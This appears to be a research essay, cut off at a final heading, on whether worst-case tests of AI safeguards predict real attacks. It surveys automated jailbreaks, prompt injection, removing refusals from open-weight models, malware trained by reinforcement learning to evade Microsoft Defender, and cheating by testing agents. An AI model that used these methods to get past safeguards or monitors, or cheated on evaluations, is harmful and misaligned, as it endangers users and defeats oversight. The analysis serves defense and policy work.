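The formula does not include the user's skill, so a beginner who runs one of these methods with a strong model should do about as well as an expert who runs it the same way. The expertise is built into the method, whose instructions to the attacking model include hand-picked examples.

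By this reasoning, a product becomes easier to attack when someone releases a better open-weight model, even if the product hasn't changed. Companies that keep using an older model are the most exposed. The newest closed models have some protection, since open models trail them by several months.

Panfilov and colleagues also forecast that human attackers will become less effective as models improve. They represent a human by an exam score of 89.8%, so the formula predicts only about 11% success against a model that scores 95%. This is the weakest part of the argument, because a person's exam results are a poor guide to how well they can manipulate a chatbot. Human attackers also learn between attempts, as the researchers acknowledge. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, human participants collectively still did better than the automated search.

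Some models are exceptions too. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted, probably because of heavier safety training. Special training can also make a weak model a good attacker. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey that now also covers later work, describes attacker models with only 1 billion weights that learned to jailbreak much larger models. Panfilov and colleagues reply that attacker models trained against one target often do poorly against newer ones. If so, novices would depend on someone else to keep retraining the attacker models.

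### An expert's skill in a downloadable model

A project presented at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025 came closer to a tailored attack on a commercial defense. Kyle Avery of Outflank, a company that sells attack tools to professional security testers, trained a small language model to write malware that Microsoft Defender for Endpoint would miss. He started from an open-weight Qwen model with 7 billion weights and used reinforcement learning. An automatic test scored the model's programs by whether they worked and how many alerts they set off.

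According to Outflank's *Training Specialist Models* (2025), the finished model evaded the detector completely in just over 8% of attempts. It did better than much larger general models, including the then-current DeepSeek-R1, which is roughly a hundred times its size. Each attempt costs a fraction of a cent, so the low success rate is a minor obstacle. If eight attempts were independent, at least one would succeed about 49% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, since programs written by the same model are likely to share weaknesses, but Outflank reports a substantial improvement with eight tries.

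Avery could run private trials against Defender with only a copy of the product and its alerts. He had neither its weights nor its code, so the trials did not depend on a leak. The same would apply to any detector that a customer can install and test.

Avery concludes that anyone could train such a model "without knowing how to evade the product themselves". That is true in a narrow sense, because he wrote none of the malware and left the few successful examples out of the starting data, but he did have to build the automatic test. The test had to run each program safely on a fresh machine. It also had to withhold the reward for evasion until the program worked, or the model could have scored well by writing something harmless. Avery has a background in simulated attacks, and Windows Central reported that the project took him about three months and cost $1,500 to $1,600. The slides for his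 talk, *Training Specialist Models* (2025), put the computing cost at $250 for the first stage of training and $1,100 for the second.

For an expert, that is a cheap way to automate months of future work. A novice could hardly have trained the model, but didn't need to, because Outflank published it. Publication also let Microsoft study the model's output and update the detector. After an update, the novice would again need someone able to retrain the model, and Outflank kept the training code private.

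### What still stops a novice

The first obstacle for an unskilled attacker is access to the target, because many attack tools are built for users who have the defense's code or a working copy of it. A product built on public weights gives a novice much of what these tools require. With a closed product, the novice has to attack through an ordinary account, which works for conversational jailbreaks but not for gradient methods.

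Computing power is less of an obstacle than it might seem. The attacks by Hagendorff and colleagues and the best agent in the hacking contest needed only access to hosted models. Training a new attacker or running a gradient search takes data-center hardware, as in *Claudini*, but judging by Avery's bill, an ordinary criminal could afford to rent it.

Checking the results may be the hardest part to automate. Participants in the hacking contest complained that faulty reasoning, invented facts and broken code wasted their time. But the contest confirmed correct answers immediately, and the absence of an alert is a clear sign that malware has evaded detection. Instructions for making a poison have no such immediate check, and even Hagendorff and colleagues could not confirm that all the harmful answers they collected were accurate. A novice who jailbreaks a chatbot may get a confident but wrong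 answer and have no way to tell.

Panfilov and colleagues found that changing the model that graded the attempts barely affected the chance that at least one of 25 jailbreaks worked. But the chance that the top-rated jailbreak worked rose with the grader's ability. Poor judgment therefore matters little when an attacker can try every jailbreak, and much more when the first failure might get the account closed.

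Hosted models also refuse some requests for help with an attack. Several contest participants called this the most frustrating part of using AI, and Avery says refusals make commercial models unreliable for automated tools. But how much refusals hinder a user depends partly on the user's skill. The autonomous agents in the contest ran on Claude models and did not have the same trouble, so some of the participants' refusals may have come from badly worded requests.

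Open-weight models largely remove this last obstacle. Panfilov and colleagues removed the refusals from 22 of them with a short round of extra training that left their general abilities intact. Novices don't have to do this themselves, since thousands of altered models are available for download. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) adds that attackers may prefer to run open models on their own machines because no provider keeps a record of their requests.

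Attackers must still choose between a convenient model and a strong one. An altered model that fits on a home computer is usually a weaker attacker, and weaker attackers succeed less often on the curve above. The strongest open models need either rented hardware, which is harder to set up, or a hosting service, which can see what its customers ask. This tradeoff matters less to a capable attacker, since the open-weight Kimi K2.6 did as well as Claude in *Claudini*.

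Xu and colleagues go further and claim that agents already let attackers with limited skills carry out complex attacks. They cite the tools' performance as evidence, including a system that gained control of a target in 60% of runs at $0.30 to $0.60 per run. These results come from tools operated by researchers, so they don't show how often a beginner would choose the right tool, install it correctly and recognize when it had failed.

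### Longer hacking tasks as an indirect sign

Users need to understand less about an attack when an agent can do more of it without help. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, tracks how much hacking models can do on their own. The institute estimates how long each test task would take a human expert, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. With a fixed limit on how much text it could process, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached this success rate on tasks that would take an expert 16 minutes.

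In November 2025, AISI estimated that the figure was doubling every 8 months, which means growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, it estimated that the figure had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, or growing almost sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than either trend predicted. Mythos Preview completed all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt, so these tests can no longer measure its limit.

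The direction is clear, but the exact rate is uncertain because AISI timed human experts on little more than a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. The tasks are self-contained exercises, and none involves a novice. They show how much work an agent can take over, but a beginner may still fail to give it the right job.

Hacking skill is also an imperfect proxy for skill at breaking machine learning defenses. A hacker typically looks for a definite flaw in a program and can tell at once whether exploiting it worked. A defense against adversarial examples may have no such flaw, so the attacker has to search for inputs that the model gets wrong and recognize when a search failed because of a spoiled gradient rather than a strong defense. Prompt injection and jailbreaking depend more on persuasion. In tests by Panfilov and colleagues, a model's scores in subjects such as psychology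 and philosophy predicted its success as an attacker better than its scores in science and mathematics did.

The proxy probably works best for the early stages of an attack on an image defense, where the agents that Carlini and colleagues tested struggled mainly with ordinary software problems.

An agent that breaks into a company's servers by conventional hacking might copy the detector's weights, which would make its user a full-knowledge attacker. It might instead steal the data or money the detector was supposed to protect, which would make an attack on the model unnecessary.

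## What still holds real attackers below the worst case?

Attackers who target a closed service face obstacles that a worst-case test leaves out. The provider can keep its safeguard models secret, ban accounts, limit queries and patch the weaknesses it learns about. Many attackers also have no reason to attempt a difficult attack while an easier one works. Some services have become much harder to break, but AI agents make it easier to attempt attacks. Hardly any of these obstacles affect someone who runs a public model on their own machine.

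### How much harder closed models have become to break

In December 2025, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two leading systems released six months apart. Expert testers looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, meaning one method that works on most of the harmful requests in that area that a system should refuse. On the first system, an expert found and applied a publicly known weakness in 10 minutes. On the second, the testers had to develop a new jailbreak, which took more than 7 hours, about 40 times the effort.

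The finished jailbreaks worked about equally well on both systems. In the worst-case formula, the success rate of capable attackers therefore stayed high, while the share of attackers who could manage the attack presumably fell. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did. The stronger safeguards widened the worst-case gap, which protects the provider from most people but not from a determined expert who can spend a working day on the attack. AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

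Two systems can't establish a general trend, and biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended subjects. AISI broke some other recent systems with basic, widely available jailbreaks, and it often found the same model easier to break on other subjects. It also compared models' scores on GPQA, a difficult science exam, with their resistance to attacks from a public contest. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. This fits poorly with the curve by Panfilov and colleagues, in which more capable targets were harder to jailbreak. The results may differ because AISI's data came from human attackers and Panfilov's from language models. AISI attributes resistance mostly to how much work a developer puts into its safeguards.

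Newer tests suggest that experts can still bypass safeguards. The security vendor Penligent reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, some of them within hours. AISI had extensive grey-box access, which ordinary customers don't have, so these times are closer to the worst case than to what a real attacker would need. The tests also covered a different subject from the one in which the 40-fold rise was measured, so they don't show whether that rise has continued.

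### Secret safeguards, bans and query limits

The three trends affect each of a closed service's defenses differently.

| Obstacle | Public weights | Leaks and theft | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret safeguard models | Little effect, unless the safeguard itself is public | Can end the secrecy | Can learn a filter's habits by trial and error |
| Account bans | Fewer flagged attempts, if attacks transfer | Same, with a more exact practice copy | Can switch between accounts automatically |
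| Query limits | Private practice replaces some queries | Private practice replaces nearly all queries | Can choose each attempt more carefully |
| Patching | No effect on the hosted service | A stolen copy stays unpatched | Can find a replacement attack sooner |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the many layers of defense such a service may have. Two of the three GPT-5.6 models run with activation classifiers, which monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an answer partway through. Other systems scan certain conversations for unsafe output or look for suspicious patterns across several conversations. An attacker who practices on an open model has no copy of these defenses.

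OpenAI also tested the models against jailbreaks without the full set of safeguards. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, resisted them about as well as its recent predecessors did. OpenAI's claim that these are its most robust safeguards yet therefore rests largely on the layers around the model. Those layers are useful partly because attackers can't study them, so leaking their design could do more damage than leaking how OpenAI trained the model to refuse.

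Bans make failed attempts expensive. If a provider closes an account after a certain number of flagged queries, the attacker pays roughly:

*cost of accounts = (flagged queries needed ÷ flags before a ban) × price of an account*

Account bans are a much better defense against long automated searches than against the short ones that Nasr and colleagues used on agents. If a service bans an account after 10 flags and a new account costs $20, an attack that needs 800 flagged queries uses up 80 accounts and costs $1,600, while one that needs 14 uses up two accounts and costs $40. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) describes a long search, an automated attack that got past well-defended safeguards but caused so many flags that many real services would have banned the attacker.

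Organized attackers can treat bans as a routine expense, as the companies accused of distilling frontier models reportedly did. Identity and payment checks make each account more expensive, but they also inconvenience honest customers.

### Fast patches and slow ones

When a provider patches a hosted model, every customer gets the new version at once, because all requests run on the provider's machines. The attacker must then find another way in. If an attack works for a time *T* before the patch and a replacement takes a time *D* to find, an attacker who keeps searching has a working attack for this share of the time:

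*T ÷ (T + D)*

The table applies this to AISI's two search times and two invented patching times.

| Time to find a new jailbreak | Patch after 7 days | Patch after 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99.9% | 86% |
| 7 hours | 96% | 12.5% |

A 40-fold increase in the effort an attack requires keeps the attacker out most of the time if the provider patches hourly, but makes almost no difference if it patches weekly. Stronger safeguards therefore help a provider most if it also notices attacks quickly. Real providers do worse than the table suggests, because attackers can keep jailbreaks in reserve and a patch may block only one wording of an attack.

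OpenAI says it reproduces the jailbreaks people report to it, fixes them and tests again, but this leaves out jailbreaks that nobody reports. Automation could shift the balance either way, because an agent that finds replacement jailbreaks faster shortens *D*, while automatic detection and repair shorten *T*.

Developers can't patch downloaded copies of a published model, so *T* has no limit and the share is effectively 100%, however long the first jailbreak took to find. AISI also broke open-weight models much faster than well-defended closed ones, and about as fast as less protected closed services.

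### The cheapest method that works

Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can choose a model that is easier to break than the best-defended one. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI built a toolkit that automatically recombines known jailbreak techniques, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models. It then estimated how much an attacker with the toolkit would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

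For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to get harmful information in every subject tested, and $24 was enough for cyberattacks alone. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. These prices are for an attacker who already has the toolkit and makes little effort. For some models, an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also held some attacks back, so the two stronger models may be easier to break than it estimates.

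An attacker who can choose among models will use the one that is easiest to misuse, however much other companies spend on safeguards. If an open model with its refusals removed can do the job, the attacker has no safeguards to break. The safeguards on the best closed models then protect only the abilities that open models lack. AISI calls the delay before open models catch up an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can prepare for an ability that criminals can't yet easily get. The buffer is short because open models are only months behind.

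A thief who wants money from one company's customers can't switch models so easily. If that company's agent runs on GPT-5.6, an attack that works on Grok is useful only if it also works on GPT-5.6. But the thief can still use another method, such as an ordinary phishing email, which is why critics of worst-case tests doubt that tailored attacks will be common.

Whether tailoring an attack pays depends on the development cost and the number of victims. In a hypothetical example, a crude attack costs $10 per success, while a tailored one costs $5,000 to develop and then 10 cents per success. The tailored attack becomes cheaper overall after about 500 successes. If an AI agent cuts the development cost to $100, it becomes cheaper after about 10.

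Better defenses can also push attackers to tailor their attacks, because crude ones fail. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tried four families of automated jailbreaks on 7,826 harmful requests. The two models stopped nearly all attacks that disguised a request in a fixed way, and most of the successful attacks revised each attempt based on the last. An attacker who won't switch to another model therefore has to use an adaptive method, which automated tools now provide.

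### What threat reports would miss

AI companies publish reports on the misuse they discover. These are the most obvious place to look for tailored attacks on defenses, but they can only cover attackers the companies have noticed. In 2026, for instance, Anthropic said it had banned and reported accounts that misused Claude, after the discovery that someone had used it "in ways that could support biological weapons development". CBS News points out that this discovery was possible partly because Claude runs on a closed system that Anthropic oversees. Nobody has comparable records for a model running on a criminal's own computer.

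Good attacks are also the least likely to appear in such records. An attacker who practiced on a private copy may leave only one successful request in the log, and it looks much like normal use. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 attackers tailor their attacks, and that a company notices 5% of the tailored attackers and half of the others. On average, it would find 0.5 tailored attackers and 495 ordinary ones. Tailored attacks would then make up about 0.1% of the cases in its report, though 1% of all attackers used them.

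Companies may also see in their logs that an agent followed a planted instruction but be unable to tell whether the attacker wrote it by hand, copied it or optimized it against that product's defense. Investigators would usually need the attacker's tools or notes to confirm that an attack was tailored.

*CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a vulnerability database entry for EchoLeak, a flaw through which a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot disclose private data without the user clicking anything. Two other entries describe flaws in GitHub Copilot that could let an attacker run code on a user's machine. These entries prove that attackers could have exploited commercial agents, but not that criminals did.

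### Automated testing before release

A developer has the weights, the code and every detail of its own defenses, so it can run the worst-case attack before anyone else does. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, and it planned to continue after release. At a hypothetical price of $1 per GPU hour, the pre-release search would have cost over $700,000, more than 50 times FAR.AI's lower estimate for breaking the model.

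OpenAI also trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, by having it compete against other models and rewarding the attacks that worked. The company considers GPT-Red particularly strong at prompt injection.

OpenAI's models have improved against injections the company already knows about. In its test of searches and tool calls, the score for resisting attacks rose from 0.423 for GPT-5.1 to 0.697 for GPT-5.4 and 0.910 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On another set, which targets connections to outside services, Sol scored a perfect 1.000. Good scores on known attacks are weak evidence about adapted ones, so the work with GPT-Red may be more informative. But OpenAI scores GPT-Red's attacks by averaging over many attempts, and an average can look good even if a persistent attacker eventually succeeds.

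### Training the defender against a changing attacker

*CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of contest part of a model's training. The researchers observed that most defenses learn to recognize injections that are blunt and out of place. They rewrote 48 standard attacks by hand so that the harmful step looked like a natural part of the task and came several steps later. The success rate rose from 6.2% to 20.8% against Meta-SecAlign, and from 8.3% to 54.2% against a detector called TSGuard.

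In each round of CoDeL's training, an attacking program searches for injections that still fool the current model, and favors those whose effect comes late. The model then trains on these failures. It earns rewards for refusing the injection and for continuing with the user's task, so it can't do well by abandoning the task. Over ten rounds, the attacking program's success rate fell from 29.4% to 3.2%. When the researchers kept the model fixed and let only the attacking program improve, the rate rose from 27.3% to 66.2%.

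They then tested the finished defense on attacks it had not been trained on. The first column below is for agents running on Qwen2.5-7B. Without a defense, attackers fooled these agents 36.4% of the time.

| Defense | AgentDojo's attacks | AutoDojo | ASPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 17.0% | about 42% | 29.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 6.8% | 18.9% | 17.5% |
| CoDeL | 4.2% | 8.1% | 12.4% |

CoDeL also raised the share of ordinary tasks that the Qwen agent completed, from 63.2% to 77.9%. The evidence from adaptive attacks is weaker than the table suggests. AutoDojo's attacker has only a few rounds and no knowledge of the defense. Yang and colleagues describe ASPI as adaptive, but Liang and colleagues describe it as a collection of 728 scenarios, which sounds more like a fixed test. Neither test involved an attacker with CoDeL's weights, and the protected models had only 7 or 8 billion weights.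 CoDeL stops learning when training ends, so an operator has to retrain the model to deal with new attacks.

### Defenses that write new rules

CAITLYN updates itself after release. Its fast part checks incoming text with simple scripts and then with a language model. Its slow part analyzes attacks that got through, writes new detection rules, and tests them on attacks and harmless text before using them.

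Liang and colleagues tested CAITLYN on a new set of injections hidden in ordinary-looking content, such as a supplier's contact details. Before any update, these attacks succeeded 77% to 80% of the time against three agents. CAITLYN's slow part then received the missed attacks and produced four new rules, which reduced the success rate to about 39%. That figure appears to include attacks that CAITLYN had just learned from. In a separate test, where nine families of attack arrived one after another, CAITLYN detected 16 of 100 unseen attacks before the updates and 30 afterward.

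The researchers also gave an attacker the source of the four new rules and up to five tries at rewriting each attack. Of 113 attacks that the rules had blocked, 50 contained details that the attacker couldn't change without abandoning its goal. The attacker got 38 of the other 63 past the rules. After one update on these 38, CAITLYN caught them all. False alarms on harmless text rose from 0.4% to 2.0%. For a company whose agents read 10,000 harmless documents a day, that would mean 200 false alarms instead of 40.

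The test ended with the defender's move, so it doesn't show how many attacks would have passed after five more tries. It also supplied the successful attacks directly, whereas a company would have to notice them first. By default, CAITLYN waits an hour between updates and makes at most ten a day, to keep attackers from running up its costs. Five automated rewrites would probably take much less than an hour. Self-updating defenses can limit how long an attack keeps working, but the first victims still have little protection.

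### When defenders need open weights

Safeguards that stop attackers can also hinder the people investigating an attack. Hugging Face used open-weight models after its break-in because closed models had blocked its work. CBS News reported that these included Claude Opus and Fable, and that the blocked work was reverse engineering.

Such conflicts may become more common as providers tighten their safeguards. OpenAI says its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, and it acknowledges that this causes friction for harmless users. *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes OpenAI's program for vetted defenders, which covers malware analysis and incident response and includes a model that refuses fewer requests for sensitive security work. A company that joins before an incident may not need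 an open model, but one that applies during an attack could lose valuable time.

Open weights also let operators strengthen their own products. CoDeL retrains the agent's model, which a customer of a closed service can do only if the provider allows it. CAITLYN can run on many models. Liang and colleagues compared nine of them on one set of attacks, using the same model for the agent and its defense. With the open-weight GLM-5.3, no attack succeeded, and each case cost $0.0035. Claude Fable 5 matched that result at 24 times the cost, but it completed 55.4% of the tasks safely, compared with 37.5% for GLM-5.3.

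## For which systems do these trends strengthen the case for worst-case standards?

These trends strengthen the case most for open-weight models that attackers run themselves, because worst-case results already describe ordinary misuse of those models. They also strengthen it for models inside apps, but much less for closed services that monitor their users and keep their safeguard models private. Those services still need worst-case tests for harms so severe that even one successful attack would be unacceptable.

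### From the trends to the standard

If more attackers have full knowledge of their targets, and more can tailor attacks to them, worst-case tests should predict the results of real attacks better than they used to.

Public weights have given attackers more knowledge. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models and that much of this use is hard to track. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and the owner of Cursor used them for customer assistance, coding and inventory. Poor tracking also hinders attackers, who may not know which public model a product runs on.

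Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that Microsoft and Nvidia, in joint guidance, point out that risk depends on how a company uses a model and what safeguards it adds, as well as on whether the weights are open. But closed models often come with the provider's filters and monitoring, while open models are often distributed as files without them. A company that switches from a closed model to an open one may therefore lose those safeguards at the same time as its attackers gain access to the model's weights.

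So far, attackers mostly lack the knowledge of the best closed models that worst-case tests assume they have. In *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report from the fall of 2026, Alper notes that the public knows of few cases in which hostile actors stole a model's weights.

The premise about skill has better support, at least for people who already have a good tool. The automated attacker in *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Zheng and Wang, 2026) needed 594 queries to build its collection of attacks on Claude Code and 634 for Codex, while the other automated methods needed between 826 and 3,365. With one try per new case, its attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for the best rival. However, on one of the three benchmarks, attacks that anyone could copy from the benchmark itself did about as well. No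 one has shown that a beginner could get the same results from such a system.

Even if both premises hold, the prediction can fail because attackers choose an easier method. For example, thieves may telephone customers instead of trying to evade a fraud detector, and a worst-case test of the detector does little to predict the resulting losses.

Some researchers defend the worst-case standard without relying on predictions about real attackers. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defense works at all, not how hard it is to break. As in cryptography, they assume that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power. They would give no credit to a defense that a cluster of GPUs can beat in 24 hours. For someone who accepts this reasoning, the standard was right even when few attackers had that much knowledge and computing power. The three trends matter more to people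 who judge a defense by the losses it prevents.

### How the gap can widen while security gets worse

Automation helps testers as well as attackers. When testers find a stronger attack, the measured worst case gets worse, and the gap can grow even though real attackers are also succeeding more often. In symbols, the gap is:

*gap = (1 − c) × (w − r)*

Here *c* is the share of capable attackers, *w* is their success rate, and *r* is everyone else's. In the example below, the values of *w* are the success rates *Claudini* reports for the best published method and for the agent's best program against OpenAI's public safeguard model. The other inputs are invented.

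| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Capable share (*c*) | 1% | 20% |
| Capable attackers' success (*w*) | 47.5% | 80% |
| Everyone else's success (*r*) | 5% | 10% |
| Expected attack success | 5.4% | 24% |
| Worst-case gap | 42 points | 56 points |

Real attacks succeed more than four times as often, but the gap between the test and reality has widened. The capable share would have had to reach about 40% to keep the gap from growing. A critic could correctly cite the wider gap as proof that the test is still pessimistic, but the company would be losing far more to attackers than before.

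The measured worst-case success rate can't exceed 100%, and agent-written programs have already reached that limit against Meta-SecAlign-70B, making it print a chosen word in every test case. Once the measured rate is 100%, the gap between it and the success rate of real attackers can only shrink, as more attackers become capable or the less capable ones improve.

Many published defenses are probably far from that point, because their designers tested them against attacks that were too weak. *AutoDojo* cites a 2020 study that broke thirteen defenses whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. For such defenses, better automation will first correct the test results.

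### The gap for four kinds of system

The next table applies the formula to four systems, first under present conditions and then in a future where cheap agents build tailored attacks. All the inputs are assumptions chosen to be roughly consistent with the experiments. "Capable" attackers have everything the attacker has in the worst-case test, including the main model's weights.

| System | Capable share | Capable attackers' success | Everyone else's success | Expected success | Gap in points |
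|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model run by the attacker | 80% → 95% | 99% | 50% | 89% → 97% | 10 → 2 |
| Detector inside an app | 10% → 32% | 90% | 20% | 27% → 42% | 63 → 48 |
| Closed service with a public safeguard model | 1% → 2% | 70% | 5% → 15% | 6% → 16% | 64 → 54 |
| Closed, monitored service with a private safeguard model | 0.5% → 1% | 70% | 2% → 4% | 2% → 5% | 68 → 65 |

For the open-weight model, an attack succeeds if the model complies with a harmful request, whether or not the answer is useful. The share of attackers who can succeed is high even without agents, because an attacker can download a copy whose refusals someone else has removed. Agents can therefore raise that share only a little, and the case for testing such a model without its refusals was already strong before agents became available.

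For the detector, half of the attackers are assumed to extract the model or obtain a copy. At present, 40% of those can build a tailored attack, and half of that group find it worthwhile, so 10% of all attackers meet all three conditions. If agents raise both the 40% and the 50% to 80%, that share rises to 32%. If only skill improves, it rises to 20%, and expected attack success is 34% instead of the 42% expected when both rise. The case for the worst-case standard therefore depends heavily on whether attackers find it worthwhile to evade the detector. It is stronger for malware or bank fraud than for an app that identifies birds.

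A public safeguard model doesn't give outsiders the rest of a closed service, so it hardly changes the share of capable attackers, but it helps some of the others. Under the table's assumptions, a quarter of these other attackers learn to practice on a copy of the safeguard model and then succeed 45% of the time, while the rest still succeed 5% of the time. The operator should therefore test the safeguard model against attackers who have its weights, even if it tests the main model only through queries.

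The same approach suits a company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers behind private filters. Outsiders have the model's weights but can't retrain the copy that serves customers. The company should give testers the open-weight model but count an attack as successful only if it works against the whole product, including the filters.

Automation doubles attackers' expected success against the private, monitored service, but expected success is still 65 points below the worst-case score. That score would be a very poor forecast of this company's ordinary losses.

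### When one success is enough

These averages can be dangerously reassuring when a single success causes a catastrophe. Suppose that 500 attackers act independently and each has a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

*1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%*

If 500 attackers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, five of them succeed on average. The operator could truthfully report that its defenses stop 99% of attackers, and a catastrophe would still be almost certain. The 1% must be the chance of completing every step needed to cause the harm, because many people who got instructions for a weapon out of a model would be unable to build it.

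To keep the total risk below 5%, the operator would have to lower each attacker's chance of success to about 0.01%. Random testing can hardly confirm a rate that low, because about 30,000 attempts would all have to fail before the operator could be 95% confident of it. Searching for the best attack is a more practical way to look for rare failures.

An average success rate of 1% might also hide a few very good attackers. Five experts who always succeed and 495 amateurs who never do would have the same average. If the operator tested its system with 50 people chosen at random from this group, it would miss all five experts about 59% of the time.

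Attackers who share tools are not independent. If all 500 run the same program, and that program has a 1% chance of working against the product, the chance of any success is 1%. With ten unrelated programs, each with a 1% chance, it is 9.6%. But when a shared program works, it works for everyone who has it, so breaches are less frequent but involve many more attackers.

In Nasr and colleagues' contest, the more than 500 participants produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. Participants could learn from each attempt, so the contest was a harder test than 500 independent tries. A criminal with something to gain could learn the same way.

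### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss before releasing it

OpenAI has already run something close to a worst-case test on an open-weight model. Before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models, in August 2025, it tried to make the larger one as dangerous as possible. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They saw a basic flaw in earlier release tests, which measured how often the released version of a model refused harmful requests, even though a determined attacker would alter that version.

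The team imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a budget of at least a million dollars for computing. This attacker couldn't build such a model from scratch but could train it much further. OpenAI then played the part with its own best methods:

1. It used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model's general abilities stayed intact.
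2. It trained the model on biology tasks with a web browser, including the detection of errors in laboratory procedures.
3. In a separate run, it trained the model on 264 hacking-contest challenges.
4. It compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with open models from other companies.

The effect was largest in biology. The released model scored zero on one set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. The retrained model did better than human experts, who scored about 20%. A refusal test would have revealed almost nothing about what this attacker could get from the model. However, the retrained model was still worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

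OpenAI's o3 did better than the retrained gpt-oss on all but one of the company's own biology tests. On tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, the two did about equally well on average, and the retrained gpt-oss scored 3 to 5 points higher than the open model DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

Extra training hardly improved the model's hacking. Its scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and it completed none of the simulated networks without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals did not help the attacker. Most failures came from poor time management, clumsy use of tools and giving up too soon.

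OpenAI used a threshold called "High" to interpret the results. In biology, a model reaches it by giving novices meaningful help with creating known threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model fell below the threshold in both biology and hacking. The card also says that developers should test the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify an open model.

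This changes what a worst-case test measures. The testers knew the refusals would not hold, so they measured what the model could do without them. That depends on the model's ability, which a developer can limit only before release. OpenAI tried to limit it in gpt-oss by roughly halving several sets of biology data in the model's training, but the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a comparable model trained without that reduction.

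OpenAI was judging its own product, although it involved outside testers. It had better training methods than almost any attacker in 2025, which makes the low hacking scores more convincing. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools were simple, and that an attacker might restore the missing knowledge by training the model further on the documents OpenAI had filtered out. Future attackers will have better methods than OpenAI had in 2025.

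The decision to release gpt-oss rested partly on a comparison with other open models. On most of the biology tests, at least one of them already scored about as well as gpt-oss. The team didn't retrain those models, so it probably underestimated them and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. Such comparisons can also justify too much, because each new model may be only slightly more dangerous than the last while a series of them crosses a threshold that no single release would have been allowed to cross. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that developers also judge absolute risk.

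### Agent-written attacks as a minimum test

*Claudini* proposes a minimum standard for everyone who publishes a defense. It argues that a claim of robustness isn't credible unless the defense survives attacks that an AI agent has developed against it. It also proposes that researchers who publish a new attack tune the older methods as carefully as their own, since comparison with an untuned method makes the new attack look better than it is.

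Some designers already test their defenses against something close to a worst-case attacker. For *RATION* (2026), a system that controls what an agent may access, the researchers gave the attacker a description of the defense, the user's request and a list of the available tools. Two of their three attacks could revise themselves over as many as 200 runs per task. The rival defenses faced only attacks that the benchmark's creators had prepared in advance, which the researchers acknowledge may make the rivals look safer than they are.

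Automation makes worst-case testing affordable for small companies. The best argument against it used to be that it needed an expert's time. Suppose a tailored attack would cost a company $50,000 and has a 1% chance of happening. The expected loss is $500, so a $5,000 test by an expert isn't worth buying, but a $100 automated test is worth buying if it leads to a fix that works. The attacks in AutoAdvExBench cost only a few dollars per defense, and a company can give the agent its own code and documentation, which avoids much of the trouble the agent had with old research code.

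A system could still easily pass a minimum test because the attack was weak. *APEX* openly reports trying AutoDojo on one of its set-ups and leaving it out of the reported stress tests because it put too little pressure on the agent. A less careful designer could choose a weak attack and report a good score. A sensible rule would require the attack to first break an undefended or poorly defended version of the same system.

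A defense can also resist attacks by refusing to do much. In *APEX*'s tests, a rival product, StackOne, rejected more tool use under adaptive attack, so it completed fewer ordinary tasks. Any minimum test therefore has to count the legitimate work that the system still completes.

Someone also has to check how the testing agent got its score. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported finding cheating by AI models in all of its tests of hacking ability. The agents in *Claudini* cheated too. Without a check on new cases, a cheating attacker could make a sound defense look broken, or use up its budget on tricks and miss real flaws.

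The agents' attacks in *Claudini* also require gradients, so a closed service's developer can run them but its customers can't. The equivalent for outside testers would be an agent that searches for attacks through an ordinary account, with no more attempts than a real attacker could make.

### The case against the standard for closed services

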